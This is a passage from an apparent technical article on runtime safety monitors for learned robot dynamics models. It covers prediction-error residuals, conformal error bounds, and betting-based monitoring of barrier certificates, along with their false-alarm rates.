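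*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested residuals from a learned model on a benchmark in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The data were 700 normal sequences and 5,250 artificially altered ones. Plain prediction error gave an altered sequence a higher score than a normal one 98.2% of the time, slightly better than two more elaborate scores. This figure is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate at a usable threshold. The monitor observed only the pusher and its goals, so it would have missed a wrong prediction of the block's motion.

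Some safety filters keep updating both the model and its error bound. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes one that sets the bound from a queue of recent prediction errors. The controller's limits therefore change along with the model, which avoids one problem with adaptive monitors. A sudden change in the dynamics can still take effect before the queue contains enough new errors. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) adds that sensors do not directly measure the gap between the true and learned dynamics, so a filter that bounds this gap has to infer it from motion over several steps.

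### A policy that moves and changes

Model error often depends on the plant's state, and the policy determines which states the plant visits. If the box's true coefficient is 0.92 instead of 0.9, the error is 0.02*x*. A policy that keeps the box at 4 produces an error of 0.08, which is small enough for the proof to hold. If retraining yields a policy that keeps it at 12, the error becomes 0.24 and the guarantee no longer holds, although nothing in the box has changed. Years without an alarm under the first policy would be no evidence that the model is accurate enough for the second.

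Aircraft also encounter new conditions, but their manufacturers test them across a defined range of speeds and altitudes. Retraining a learned policy can quickly change the conditions it encounters. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that accurate predictions on recorded flights do not establish that a controller using the model will be stable or safe, partly because the controller changes the data.

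Counting how often a safety layer steps in is no substitute for a residual, because the count can differ widely for the same model error. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a layer that overrides the policy when a model predicts trouble one step ahead. The true mass was 70% of the model's value for both a pendulum and a quadrotor. The layer acted on about 30% of steps for the pendulum, which had a safety margin of 1.9 degrees, and on at most 0.2% for the quadrotor, which had a margin of 9 degrees.

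### Thresholds without fleet data

Boeing could check its monitors against several million flight records, but a new policy on a new robot may have only a few hours of data, too little to establish a low false-alarm rate. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a rule based on prediction error fired on 10% of eligible steps under the training dynamics and on 56% after the largest mild change. The researchers decline to call this detection, because they measured neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection delay.

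Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do not need healthy recordings. A barrier certificate is a function B of the plant's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, the plant's chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most B's starting value. Training can produce such a function, but it checks the last condition only on samples.

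The monitor in effect bets that B will rise. It starts with M = 1 and updates it after each step:

M ← M × (1 + λ (B_new − B_old))

The monitor sets the stake λ before the new reading arrives, and keeps it small enough that M cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, M is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm level of 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5%.

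The simplest stake, λ = 1/B, makes M equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. The alarm then sounds when B reaches 20 times its starting value, which is 0.4 if B starts at 0.02 but 2 if it starts at 0.1. By the time B reaches 2, the plant may have left the safe region. Cao and colleagues instead use a stake that depends on recent changes in B and drops to zero when B has mostly been falling.

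In simulations with valid certificates and the standard alarm level, the adaptive stake gave false alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state. Further simulations tested two invalid certificates, with a stricter alarm level early in each run. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of starting states with the adaptive stake and from about 20% with the simplest stake. In one of these two cases, the plant never left its safe region, so the alarms were correct about the certificate but did not warn of actual danger.

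They then tested a robot arm running a learned policy on three tasks, with six faults such as commands rotated by 90 degrees or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 19. They had lowered the early alarm level to react faster; with the standard level, the arm left its workspace in 40 runs. There were no alarms in fault-free runs, but with the lowered level their theorem allows false alarms in up to about 27% of runs.

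Some of the remaining exits took only 35 to 39 steps, too few for the evidence to build up. Stricter false-alarm limits would make this worse. At 50 steps a second, a 400-step run lasts 8 seconds, so a 5% limit per run permits up to 22 false alarms an hour. A limit of one false alarm in 100,000 hours would raise the alarm level from 20 to 45,000,000. Because the evidence multiplies from step to step, reaching that level would take about six times as many steps at the same rate of growth.
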